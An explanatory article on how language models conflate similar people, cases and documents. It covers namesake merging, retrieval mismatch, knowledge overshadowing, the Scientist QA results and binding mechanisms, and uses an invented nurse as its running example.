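# When AI models conflate similar people, cases, drugs or events

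## What conflation is and where it can occur

Large language models write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots, search assistants and a growing number of office tools run on them, and all of these sometimes produce false statements. Some of those statements attach a true fact to the wrong person or thing. In an invented example, a patient's daughter asks an assistant about Ellen Marsh, a nurse in Leeds. The assistant replies that Marsh has been a registered nurse for twelve years and that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019. A court did convict an Ellen Marsh of fraud that year, but she was a different person, a bookkeeper in Bristol.

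Conflation is treating two distinct entities as one, or giving one entity a fact that belongs to another. An entity is any particular thing a text can be about, such as a person, court case, drug or event. In the reply about Marsh, the nurse and the conviction are both real, but the link between them is false.

The assistant could have made other kinds of error about the nurse. If it had reported a trial that never took place, that would be fabrication, because the statement would be true of no one. If it had said she works at a hospital she left last spring, the information would be outdated, though once true of her. If it had found a correct report that a regulator had looked into a complaint against her, and wrongly concluded from it that she had lost her licence, that would be a reasoning error.

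Researchers classify most of these errors as "hallucination", meaning plausible output that is false or unsupported, and their finer categories seldom isolate conflation. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into 11 types. It separates invented entities from invented claims about real ones, but it groups confusion between individuals or events with omitted details and reversed causes and effects, under "factual inference error". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) has a class of "amalgamated" errors, in which a model wrongly blends several facts or conditions given in a single prompt (the text that the model receives). The Marsh error would fall outside this class if the conviction came from the model's training. Hallucination rates based on categories like these therefore don't show how many of the errors are conflations.

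### Four forms

Conflation takes four forms in what follows, each shown here on the invented nurse:

- Merged namesakes: the account of the nurse includes the bookkeeper's conviction, because both women are called Ellen Marsh.
- A fact moved between similar entities: the assistant credits Marsh with an award that went to another Leeds nurse with a similar career and a different name.
- A role swap: Marsh gave evidence at a colleague's trial, and the assistant makes her the defendant.
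- The wrong document used as the source: asked about Marsh's employment contract, the assistant quotes a nearly identical contract that belongs to someone else.

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a database of facts extracted from a model. The database lists Eleonora Gonzaga as an influence on Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a sixteenth-century duke of Urbino, but merges her with a namesake who married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622, about a century too late to influence the duke. Cossio mentions a role swap in which ChatGPT accused a mayor of bribery when he had been the whistleblower.

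The forms overlap somewhat. If a search about the nurse returns the bookkeeper's court report, the reply will both rely on the wrong document and merge two namesakes. Using the wrong document is still worth listing separately because it also occurs when no names match.

### Telling conflation from fabrication

An error can be called conflation only if the false statement can be traced to another identifiable entity of which it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) includes this check in its instructions for people grading machine-written biographies. The grader first reads the biography and decides whom it appears to describe, then looks for each claim on that person's Wikipedia page. If a claim is missing there, the grader checks the pages of everyone else with the same name. A claim found on one of those pages is conflation. The grader marks a claim as having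 no source only if it appears on none of them, in which case it may be fabrication.

*Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared how a research assistant and a language model named the speakers in transcripts of local government meetings. In 125 cases the two gave completely different names. In 86% of these, the model's name occurred elsewhere in the same transcript, so the model had most likely put a real participant's name on somebody else's words. Without this check, the model would have seemed to have made the names up.

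A match in this test is stronger evidence when the detail is specific. A birth year or a common job title will fit some namesake by chance, but if the court, the year and the sentence all fit the bookkeeper, coincidence is unlikely to explain the match. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the only surviving record of the bookkeeper's trial may be in a local newspaper that the checker never opens. Graders of the biographies had an easier job than most checkers will, because the models had instructions to use only the passages supplied to them. In a role swap, the second entity is another participant in the same event, so the checker should look in the report of that event.

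### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit that text well. Whatever the model retains about either Ellen Marsh is in these weights, mixed with what it retains about everyone else. The model has no separate file on each woman that an engineer could open and correct. Cossio points out that the process doesn't directly aim for accuracy, and that the model gives a true answer when the true continuation is also the probable one.

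This partly explains fabrication. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* contrasts spelling, which a model learns because it follows patterns, with a pet's birthday, an arbitrary and rarely mentioned fact that no pattern predicts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add that training and the usual ways of grading models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. So when a model's weights hold no reliable information, it tends to produce something that only looks like an answer.

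Conflation can occur without such a gap, since the weights may hold the right fact about the nurse as well as the one about her namesake, the bookkeeper. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a related distinction between "confabulation" and "semantic illusion". Confabulation persists through any change made when the model answers, such as a different prompt or more randomness in how it picks tokens. The paper hypothesizes that the relevant memory is absent or out of reach. In a semantic illusion, associations in the context make an answer seem to fit even though it conflicts with the correct facts. Most conflation is probably semantic illusion, but some cases involve both. A model that has retained nothing about the nurse can give the bookkeeper's details instead, because the memory is missing and the association is misleading.

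A model draws on its weights and, through attention, on the prompt and the reply so far. For each token, attention computes how much every earlier token should contribute to the next prediction. When the reply has reached "she was convicted of", attention brings in the earlier mentions of Ellen Marsh and the words around them. If the prompt contains articles about both women, the name is the same string of tokens in each, and only the surrounding details distinguish them, such as whether the article mentions Leeds or Bristol, or a ward or an accounts office.

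A model's training data ends at some date and contains little about most private individuals, so many assistants search for documents before they answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its two stages. A retriever searches a collection for relevant snippets, and a generator, the language model, writes an answer from them. To prepare the collection, the system cuts each document into short chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts have embeddings that are close together. The system converts the question in the same way and fetches the chunks whose embeddings are nearest to the question's.

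The distance between two embeddings measures how similar the texts are, not whether they concern the same person, case, drug or event. The standard retrieval method also embeds each chunk separately from the rest of its document. A chunk that reads "the defendant received eighteen months" may contain no name, town or date, so a model given that chunk in its prompt has little information about which defendant it refers to.

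### Where two entities can merge

The question about the nurse can go wrong at any of five points: recall, search, reading, writing and record matching.

An assistant that answers from its weights alone relies on recall. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with pairs of similar scientists. For each pair, they generated a short biography that fitted both, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked the model to choose, with web search switched off. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Over 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the candidates were given by name only. Ignorance cannot explain many of these errors, because the model had answered the separate questions correctly but failed to apply the fact when choosing between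 the two scientists. However, choosing between two named candidates is an artificial task, and the rates do not carry over to an ordinary question about one person.

When a model uses a search step, conflation can start before it generates any text. The retriever may fetch the bookkeeper's court report because it contains the right name, or a disciplinary ruling on a different nurse because the wording is close to the question. Reuter and colleagues measured document-level retrieval mismatch, the share of fetched chunks that come from a document other than the one holding the answer. In a pool of 362 documents that included non-disclosure agreements, which are mostly boilerplate apart from the parties and dates, a standard system's mismatch rate was more than 95%. The measure counts every fetched chunk, so a search that returns the right clause among many wrong ones still scores badly, but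 most of the text the generator receives from such a search comes from the wrong contracts.

Even if the search finds a correct article about the nurse, the model can still confuse her with her namesake when the article mentions both. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) examined errors on passages designed to mislead and found that 29.9% consisted of picking a wrong entity of the right type from the passage, such as Jane Doe instead of John Smith, or California instead of Texas.

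An assistant with accurate notes on both women can still conflate them when it writes, by describing them in one paragraph and calling both "she", so that they read as one person. Chiang and Lee found that several open models did this when given the Wikipedia pages of people who share a name. Introducing the second woman as "a different Ellen Marsh, a bookkeeper" would have prevented the error without losing any facts.

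Record matching can happen outside any conversation, when a hospital, a credit agency or a library decides which of its records concern the same person. An error at this stage enters the data and affects every later answer based on it. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) describes how hundreds of researchers were merged into one author, listed under the surname Wang, who appeared to be the most prolific in the scientific literature with 11 papers a day.

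AI agents, which are models that use tools to act on a user's behalf, also have to match requests to the right records. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. The newest Claude and GPT models never acted on the first match if the search tool listed the second reservation or included it in a count of matches. When the tool returned the first match with no sign of another, the same models acted on it in 93% to 100% of runs. Greater capability could not help them there, because the tool's output was the same as if only one reservation existed.

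### Why conflation is hard to notice

The usual way of checking a text, one claim at a time, can miss conflation. In an example from Chiang and Lee, a Llama model asked for a biography of Dick Hanley wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports the birth date for Dick Hanley the swimmer and the death date for Dick Hanley of American football. The paragraph scores 100% on FActScore, a common measure that splits a text into single claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports, yet the man it describes never existed. Citations don't solve the problem, since each sentence can cite a genuine page that supports it. A checker would have to ask whether all the pages are about the same Dick Hanley, and nothing in the paragraph suggests that they might not be.

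Automatic detectors struggle too. Xu and colleagues trained one that told hallucinated output from correct output about 89% of the time, but its F1 score was only 27 on the type of hallucination that includes confused individuals and events. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were right.) The detector often passed these errors as correct, which the researchers attributed mainly to a lack of background knowledge, particularly in smaller models. This type of hallucination is broader than conflation and the detector is small by current standards, so the score is at best weak evidence of how well current detectors catch conflation.

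Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that fluent, authoritative prose invites trust and shallow reading, but notes that the persuasive effect of hallucinations still needs empirical testing. In the invented example, the daughter has a more ordinary reason to believe the reply, because most of it is true of the nurse she has met. If she searches for "Ellen Marsh fraud", she will find a real court report that appears to confirm the rest.

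The harm conflation can do depends on the setting. Getting a swimmer's death date wrong does little damage. The stakes are high when employers, pharmacists, courts or others use the answer to decide what happens to a particular person, especially if the decision is hard to reverse. Zhao and colleagues' standard for agents takes reversibility into account. Before acting, an agent should have seen that only one record fits or have asked the user. Otherwise, it should disclose the doubt while the act can still be undone. Errors are more likely in large collections of similar items, such as drug names or standard contracts. They are also less likely to be corrected if the person concerned never sees the answer. Nurse Marsh could easily correct the reply, but the daughter has no reason to show it to her and may just ask the ward for a different nurse.

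## How facts learned about one entity displace another's

An assistant that answers from its weights alone can give the bookkeeper's details when asked about the nurse, even if its training data held accurate texts about both women. One cause is overshadowing, in which a more common fact displaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data with no false statements. The models still combined parts of different true statements into false ones, so cleaning the data could not have prevented the errors.

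### One distinguishing word

Suppose a model's training data contain fifty sentences like "Ellen Marsh of Bristol works as a bookkeeper" and five like "Ellen Marsh of Leeds works as a nurse". Of the seven words before the job title, only the town differs between the two women.

In most of these sentences, the correct word after "works as a" is "bookkeeper". During training, the model can therefore remove most of its prediction error by linking "Ellen Marsh … works as a" to "bookkeeper", whatever the town. Learning that "Leeds" changes the answer reduces the error further, but by much less. Until the model has learned the effect of the town well, it will tend to complete a prompt about Ellen Marsh of Leeds with "bookkeeper".

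Zhang and colleagues call the shared wording X_share, the distinguishing words x_a and x_b (here "Bristol" and "Leeds"), and the more common and the rarer answer Y_a and Y_b. In overshadowing, the model's probabilities after the full prompt, which combines X_share and x_b, shift towards those it would give after X_share alone. Y_a is the more likely answer to X_share alone, so the model outputs Y_a and conflates the two entities by giving an answer that is true of the other one.

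A model completed the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un. The word "singer" should have ruled him out, but the rest of the prompt fits him well. DeepSeek-V3 made a similar mistake about a paper whose title begins "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". It named Kaplan as its author, but he wrote a different, better-known paper on scaling laws.

The training data of most models are secret, so such examples don't show that frequency is the cause. The researchers therefore also tried Olmo, an open model with public training data. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. In all five prompts of this kind that they report, the model failed to meet the condition that was rarer in the data. Five chosen prompts are weak evidence, so the main experiments used artificial data.

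### Popularity, length and the overshadowing law

The law relates the error rate to three quantities. The first is relative popularity, P = m/n, where m is the number of training statements that give the more common answer and n is the number that give the rarer one. For the two Ellen Marshes, P = 50/5 = 10.

Relative length, L, compares the whole prompt with its distinguishing part, counted in tokens:

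L = (length of X_share + length of x_b) / length of x_b

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word "singer" is one token and the other words are six tokens, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. If the phrase were "a famous female pop singer" instead, the distinguishing part would be three tokens and L would fall to (6 + 3)/3 = 3. The third quantity is model size, S, the number of weights.

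The error measure is the relative hallucination rate, R = HR/RR. HR is the share of prompts about the rarer fact that get the more common fact's answer. RR, the recall rate, is the share of prompts about the more common fact that get that same answer, which is correct for them. If a model outputs "bookkeeper" for 36 of 100 Leeds prompts and for 90 of 100 Bristol prompts, R = 0.36/0.90 = 0.4. Dividing by RR matters because a model that has learned nothing about the bookkeeper will rarely give her job to the nurse, and its low HR would be mistaken for accuracy.

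Zhang and colleagues found that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity when the other two stay fixed:

R(P) = α log(P/Pc)

R(L) = β log(L/Lc)

R(S) = γ log(S/Sc)

The constants α, β and γ set how steeply R rises. Pc, Lc and Sc are the values at which each line reaches zero.

With constants invented for illustration (α = 0.4, Pc = 1) and base-10 logarithms, R is 0.4 at P = 10 and 0.8 at P = 100. Each doubling of P adds about 0.12 to R, whether from 10 to 20 or from 50 to 100, so an extra article about the bookkeeper matters less when there are already many. The logarithm also makes repair hard, because a developer would need ten times as many texts about the nurse to bring R from 0.8 back to 0.4.

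The formula cannot hold for every P. With these constants, it gives R = 1.2 at P = 1,000, which would mean the model outputs "bookkeeper" more often when that answer is wrong than when it is right. The law is best read as a description of the range the researchers tested.

### The evidence for the law

Zhang and colleagues built training sentences from randomly chosen tokens so that they could control P and L exactly. Random strings have no meaning, so only the counts and lengths could favour one answer. They varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100, holding the other at 5, and used models with 160 million to 13 billion weights. The paper gives the size of the training set as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another, but either figure is tiny compared with a commercial model's training data.

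They then checked whether the lines fitted to random strings could predict errors in English. They fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further, on small sets of made-up facts that could not have been in the models' earlier training data. In one set, five different events all took place in Dubai, while a sixth, in which a company moved its headquarters, took place in Istanbul. Other sets dealt with dates, gender, negation and logic. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%. That is a good result for lines fitted to meaningless strings, and it suggests that the effect doesn't depend on any particular subject.

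The law may still transfer poorly to namesakes. In the Dubai set, five different descriptions lead to the same answer, which encourages the model to ignore the description. But texts about the bookkeeper repeatedly mention Bristol, so the model can learn to associate the town with the job. Overshadowing between two well-described people could therefore be weaker than the law predicts for the same P.

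Zhang and colleagues also explain this theoretically, with an upper bound on the model's error when it applies the more common pattern to new text. One term of the bound is √(log(1/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With δ = 0.05, this term is about 0.55 for 5 examples and 0.17 for 50, so more examples allow a model to extend the more common pattern more reliably. The researchers interpret this to mean that recall of the rarer fact must get worse, but they do not derive that, since the bound covers only the more common pattern.

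### What happens inside the model

A model's attention is split among many heads, each of which weighs the earlier tokens differently. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined these heads during training. They used four models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and prompts of random tokens, each with four shared tokens and one distinguishing token. After every pass through the training data, they tested the model on 500 prompts about more common facts and 500 about rarer ones.

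The relative rate of overshadowing often approached 100% early in training, then fell to zero after enough passes through the data. Huang and colleagues explain this through the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. At first, more common facts account for most of the loss, so training mostly adjusts the model to predict them. Once the model predicts them well, rarer facts make up a growing share of the remaining loss, and training starts to correct errors on those too.

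A larger training set also made overshadowing start sooner, because each pass contained more examples of the common patterns. It slowed recovery too, because there were more rare facts to learn. The researchers suggest that large commercial models have not finished recovering, because their data are so vast and varied that many rare facts never get enough training. This is plausible, but the experiments used at most 26 million tokens.

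To find the heads involved, the team ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the distinguishing token. They scored each connection in the model by its effect on the choice between the right and the wrong answer, then discarded the low-scoring connections. The remaining connections form a circuit, the part of the network that matters most for this choice. The team then searched the circuit for heads that put more than 0.2 of their attention on the distinguishing token, where 0.2 is the share each token in a five-token prompt would get if attention were spread evenly. These heads appeared as overshadowing weakened and disappeared as it strengthened. In the earlier example, "Leeds" changes the answer only if some head attends to it strongly enough.

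This match in timing doesn't prove that the heads cause the recovery, since further training could produce both. In a more direct test, researchers took a fine-tuned model with 410 million weights that still gave the more common answer and cut it down to an optimised circuit, which gave the rarer one. The original weights must already have held the rarer fact. But the researchers had tuned the circuit to separate these two answers, so the result shows that recovery is possible in a chosen case but doesn't show how often it would work.

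Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, traced one case in which a language model confused two people. Their method translates the model's internal state after each layer of processing into the words it most resembles. They then replace individual words of the prompt to see which ones support the answer. The prompt described Elon Ganor, a little-known technology entrepreneur and photo artist who had founded several companies. By the last layer, the internal state most resembled words linked to Elon Musk, and the model gave Musk's name a far higher probability than Ganor's.

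Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to training texts that often pair such descriptions with Musk, but they did not count those texts, and the trace is a single example. Their larger test used prompts with ambiguous words, such as "bank" next to "river", on four models with roughly a billion weights or fewer. A score for how well the final internal state matched the intended meaning correlated with errors at −0.86. A strong correlation was to be expected, because the score is calculated from the final state using the same matrix that the model uses to choose its next word.

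### Signals for familiar names

Overshadowing would do less harm if a model declined to answer whenever it had retained little about the person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signals that control this decision. They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

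Next they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and on unknown entities. A few features were active almost exclusively on one group, and the best of these distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature, while the misspelt "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature. The real film "12 Angry Men" and the nonexistent "20 Angry Men" differed in the same way.

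The team then changed the strength of these features while the model was answering. With the unknown-entity feature turned up, the smaller Gemma model declined nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. With the known-entity feature turned up, refusals fell slightly, and the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. This is evidence that the features affect the model's behaviour and don't just correlate with it, although the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity feature seems to reduce how much later heads attend to the name, which is how the model normally retrieves facts about the entity.

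A model can respond to a name as familiar without identifying which person it refers to. If the training data contain a lot about the bookkeeper and almost nothing about the nurse, the name "Ellen Marsh" could activate the known-entity signal in a question about either of them. The model would then answer a question about the nurse using the facts available, which are the bookkeeper's. This is an inference from Ferrando and colleagues' findings, as they did not test namesakes.

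Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but signals for familiar names suppress the refusal. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model credited him with a famous image recognition paper that other people had written. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper he had written.

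### Errors when the model has both facts

The studies of overshadowing mostly used small models and artificial facts. Scientist QA, a test by Hu and colleagues, shows how larger commercial models handle real facts. In this test, a model must choose between two similar scientists.

The researchers started from 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages. They removed the names from the scientists' profiles, turned the remaining text into embeddings and looked for the most similar pairs. Two profiles can look alike because both are nearly empty, so the researchers lowered the similarity score for sparse profiles, halving it if the thinner profile listed seven attributes. The top 0.01% of pairs, minus 33 invalid items, gave the final 2,925 questions. Gemini wrote the shared description and the decisive fact for each pair, and ChatGPT filtered out faulty items.

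One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who delivered the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten. In two separate questions about the facts, which the researchers call probes, they asked whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had.

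The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, each run with less and with more reasoning before answering. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the rates describe a particular generation. In Hu and colleagues' results below, the last two columns cover the questions that gave only names.

| Model and reasoning setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Error rate where both probes were right | Share of all errors where both probes were right |
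|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 0% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23% | 3.38% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 0% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.50% | 0% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.15% | 0% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 0% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
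| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 0% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

Gemini's low error rates may overstate its accuracy, because Gemini also wrote the questions. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot and GPT-5.2 a little, but Gemini did slightly worse with it.

Errors almost disappeared when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, so the models can evidently compare two people when given the facts. But this result alone doesn't show that the models also had the facts in memory. The questions came from the same profiles, so if a profile omits an award the scientist received, a model that correctly remembers the award will disagree with the answer key unless it goes by the profile instead.

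The probes are better evidence. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both probes correctly for 76% of the questions, yet it chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. For six of the eight configurations, more than half of all errors occurred where both probes were right. Both probes were wrong in at most 5.5% of errors. A faulty answer key cannot easily explain errors where both probes were right, because the model's separate answers agreed with the key.

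Lucky guesses probably don't explain the errors that follow two correct probes either. A probe is a yes-or-no question, so a model guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time and both wrong equally often. DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, which made the most of these errors, got both probes wrong on only 51 of the 2,925 questions. Guessing should therefore have produced roughly 51 lucky pairs, but the model made 600 of these errors.

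When a model answered only one probe correctly, it made errors more often if it had missed the fact that rules out the wrong scientist than if it had missed the fact about the right one. This held in all eight configurations. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rates were 46% and 32%. In the Einstein question, recalling that Einstein won the prize therefore matters more than recalling that Witten did not.

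Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, give some evidence that models can fail to use facts they have stored. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on general-knowledge questions. When a model consistently answered a question correctly, they looked for a differently worded prompt that made it answer wrongly. They then adjusted the model's internal state in a way that can improve answers only if the knowledge is present. This removed up to 22% of the errors on facts the model had previously answered correctly, and less than 8% of the errors on facts it seemed to lack. The study covers wrong answers of every kind, so it doesn't show how often a similar entity is the cause.

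All eight configurations failed the same ten Scientist QA questions. The pairs of scientists in these questions included Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold, and Steven Weinberg and Leon Lederman. Five of the questions concerned where someone had studied or worked, and three concerned an award. Hu and colleagues take these shared failures as a sign that different models have learned the same misleading associations. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, so someone would need to check the ten questions by hand before using them to support that conclusion.

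The difficulty extends beyond scientists. On 1,500 similar questions, GPT-5.2 made errors on 7.2% of those about athletes, 9.6% of those about musicians and 17.4% of those about buildings. Detectors without access to the profiles did poorly at spotting these errors.

### Fame and particular associations

The switch from Ganor to Musk may have happened because models tend to give the more famous name. Hu and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each scientist a fame score, the average of their Wikipedia page's length, views from 2020 to 2025 and number of external links. In 61.3% of the questions, the wrong scientist was more famous than the right one.

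In all eight configurations, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. A preference for famous names should have had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning had an error rate of 8.2% on these questions and 13.5% on the others, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 with less reasoning had rates of 17.4% and 34.2%. Questions with at least one scientist in the top 1% for fame were also easier than the rest. Even when a model had answered just one probe correctly, and so lacked a clear basis for choosing, it picked the more famous scientist no more than half the time.

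Hu and colleagues reply that the misleading link is between a person and one attribute, such as a university, a prize or a field, rather than with the person as a whole. A moderately known chemist may have a very strong link to one institution. Overall fame would be a poor measure of that link's strength, and also of P in the overshadowing law, which counts statements that share particular wording. The fame result therefore doesn't refute the law, but it does rule out a simple version in which the better-known person always displaces the lesser-known one.

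Fame may make this error more likely in one way and less likely in another. A model recalls a famous wrong candidate more easily, but its training data also contains more about that person, including the fact that rules them out, which mattered a lot in the probes. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare famous and obscure candidates on questions where the model's knowledge of both is equally good.

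The tests also differ in whether the model has to come up with the right name itself. It does when answering an open question about an entrepreneur called Elon, but every Scientist QA prompt names both candidates. Fame could well influence which names a model produces while having little effect on its choice between two names in the prompt. That would reconcile the Musk example with the Scientist QA results, but a single trace is not enough to establish it.

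### What the theorem assumes

Hu and colleagues also present a theorem on how frequent associations can lead to a wrong answer. They call a cue in the prompt a key, and the relation that the model retrieves for it a task. Let k* and t* be the key and task that lead to the right answer y*, and let k_s and t_s be those that lead to the wrong answer y_s. The frequency of each pair in training is π, and z is the prompt. The theorem states that, approximately,

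P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≥ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)] ≥ 1

The first bracket compares how common the two associations were in training. The second compares how strongly each association leads to its own answer once it is active. If the misleading association was four times as common and both lead to their answers equally strongly, the wrong answer is at least about four times as likely as the right one.

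The theorem depends on three assumptions. The first is that only the two candidates and the two relations matter. The second is that each association leads almost exclusively to its own answer, and that the misleading one does so at least as strongly as the correct one. The third, and most demanding, is that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the candidates, so frequency in training decides the answer. But the prompt contains a fact meant to change that balance. The theorem therefore comes close to assuming its own conclusion, that the more common association wins.

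The researchers acknowledge that the assumption fails when a model has learned from texts that discuss both candidates together. In their more general version, the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each association by up to a factor B. The misleading associations are then sure to dominate only if they were more than B² times as common in training, or more than nine times as common when B = 3. This version is more realistic because good evidence in the prompt can overcome a moderate imbalance, but it makes the theory harder to test because B is unknown for any actual model.

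Scientist QA records only models' answers. Hu and colleagues could not see the models' training data or which associations were active inside them, and they state that they have not identified frequency as the cause of any particular error. A common association that displaces the decisive fact would explain why models fail to apply facts they can supply when asked directly. A general weakness at handling negative statements such as "never received the Nobel Prize" would also explain it, and that weakness has nothing to do with how often either scientist appeared in training. To decide between such explanations, researchers would need a model with open training data, so that they could both count the associations in the data and trace them inside the model.

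### Whether larger models overshadow more

According to the law's third equation, overshadowing increases with model size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and therefore absorb rare facts into common patterns. If so, conflation would get worse as developers build larger models.

Huang and colleagues' experiments complicate this. Their larger models began to overshadow rare facts sooner but also recovered faster, so a larger model looks worse than a smaller one early in training and better later. Zhang and colleagues trained their models until the loss stopped improving, by which time models like those in Huang's study should have recovered. The two papers don't resolve this difference, which may come from the amount of training or from the variety of rare facts in the data.

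The equation also cannot hold far beyond the model sizes it was fitted to. Suppose, for illustration, that R rose from 0.3 at 160 million weights to 0.7 at 13 billion. At a trillion weights, the same line would reach about 1.1, which again implies more "bookkeeper" answers where they are wrong than where they are right. The line must flatten at some size, but these experiments do not show which.

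Results on commercial models give little support to the claim that larger models conflate more. Scientist QA tests this only indirectly, because it doesn't compare models by size and measures wrong choices instead of R. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2% with more reasoning and no change in size, and the law has no term for reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was wrong on about 3% of questions made from some of the most confusable pairs among 9,090 scientists, though it helped write the questions, which may have given it an advantage. The claim may hold for models early in training on the same unbalanced data, but it is not a good reason to expect a large commercial model to conflate more than a small one.

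## How true facts about several people become one false account

In Scientist QA, models almost stopped confusing similar scientists once the prompt contained both profiles, so supplying text is a good remedy for faulty recall. But the model still has to track which facts in the text belong to which person, and write so that a reader can tell the people apart. If it fails at either, its answer can describe someone who never existed using only true facts from its sources.

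### Binding a fact to a person

Binding is how a model tracks which facts in a text belong to which entity. Suppose a prompt contains "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by the question "Who loves pie?" Both names would fit the question, so the model needs an internal link from pie to Ann. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models use three mechanisms for binding.

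The positional mechanism relies on order. The model locates pie in the second clause and returns the person from that clause. Earlier studies, some of which used only two or three clauses, had concluded that models retrieve facts mainly this way.

The lexical mechanism uses a word from the question as a key. If the question is what Ann loves, the model looks up the word it has linked to "Ann", regardless of where that word is in the list.

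The reflexive mechanism exists because a model can only look back at earlier words. It processes "Ann" before "pie", so nothing it stores at "Ann" can contain information about pie, and a search with "pie" as the key would not find Ann. The model instead stores a pointer to "Ann" at the word "pie". When the question mentions pie, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it back to "Ann".

All three mechanisms lead to the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. To tell them apart, the researchers ran a model on two prompts and copied its internal state at the last token of the second prompt into its run on the first.

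| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

In the second prompt, the question is about Ann, the relevant clause is the second, and the answer is "pie". In the first prompt, each of these leads to a different word. A model that relies on position now answers "jam", because that word is in the second clause. One that uses "Ann" as a key answers "ale", because Ann loves ale in the first prompt. One that follows the pointer answers "pie". If the copied state has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

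The model could also have answered "pie" because the copied state already held the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first prompt. The model did not answer "cod", which suggests that the copied state held a pointer with nothing to point to in the first prompt. When they copied the state from one layer later, the model answered "cod", because by then it had retrieved the word.

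### Long lists

The team repeated the swap on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. In lists of 20 clauses, position largely determined the answer when it pointed to one of the first or last clauses. When it pointed to a clause in the middle, it explained only about 20% of the smallest Gemma model's behaviour. The other models showed the same general pattern.

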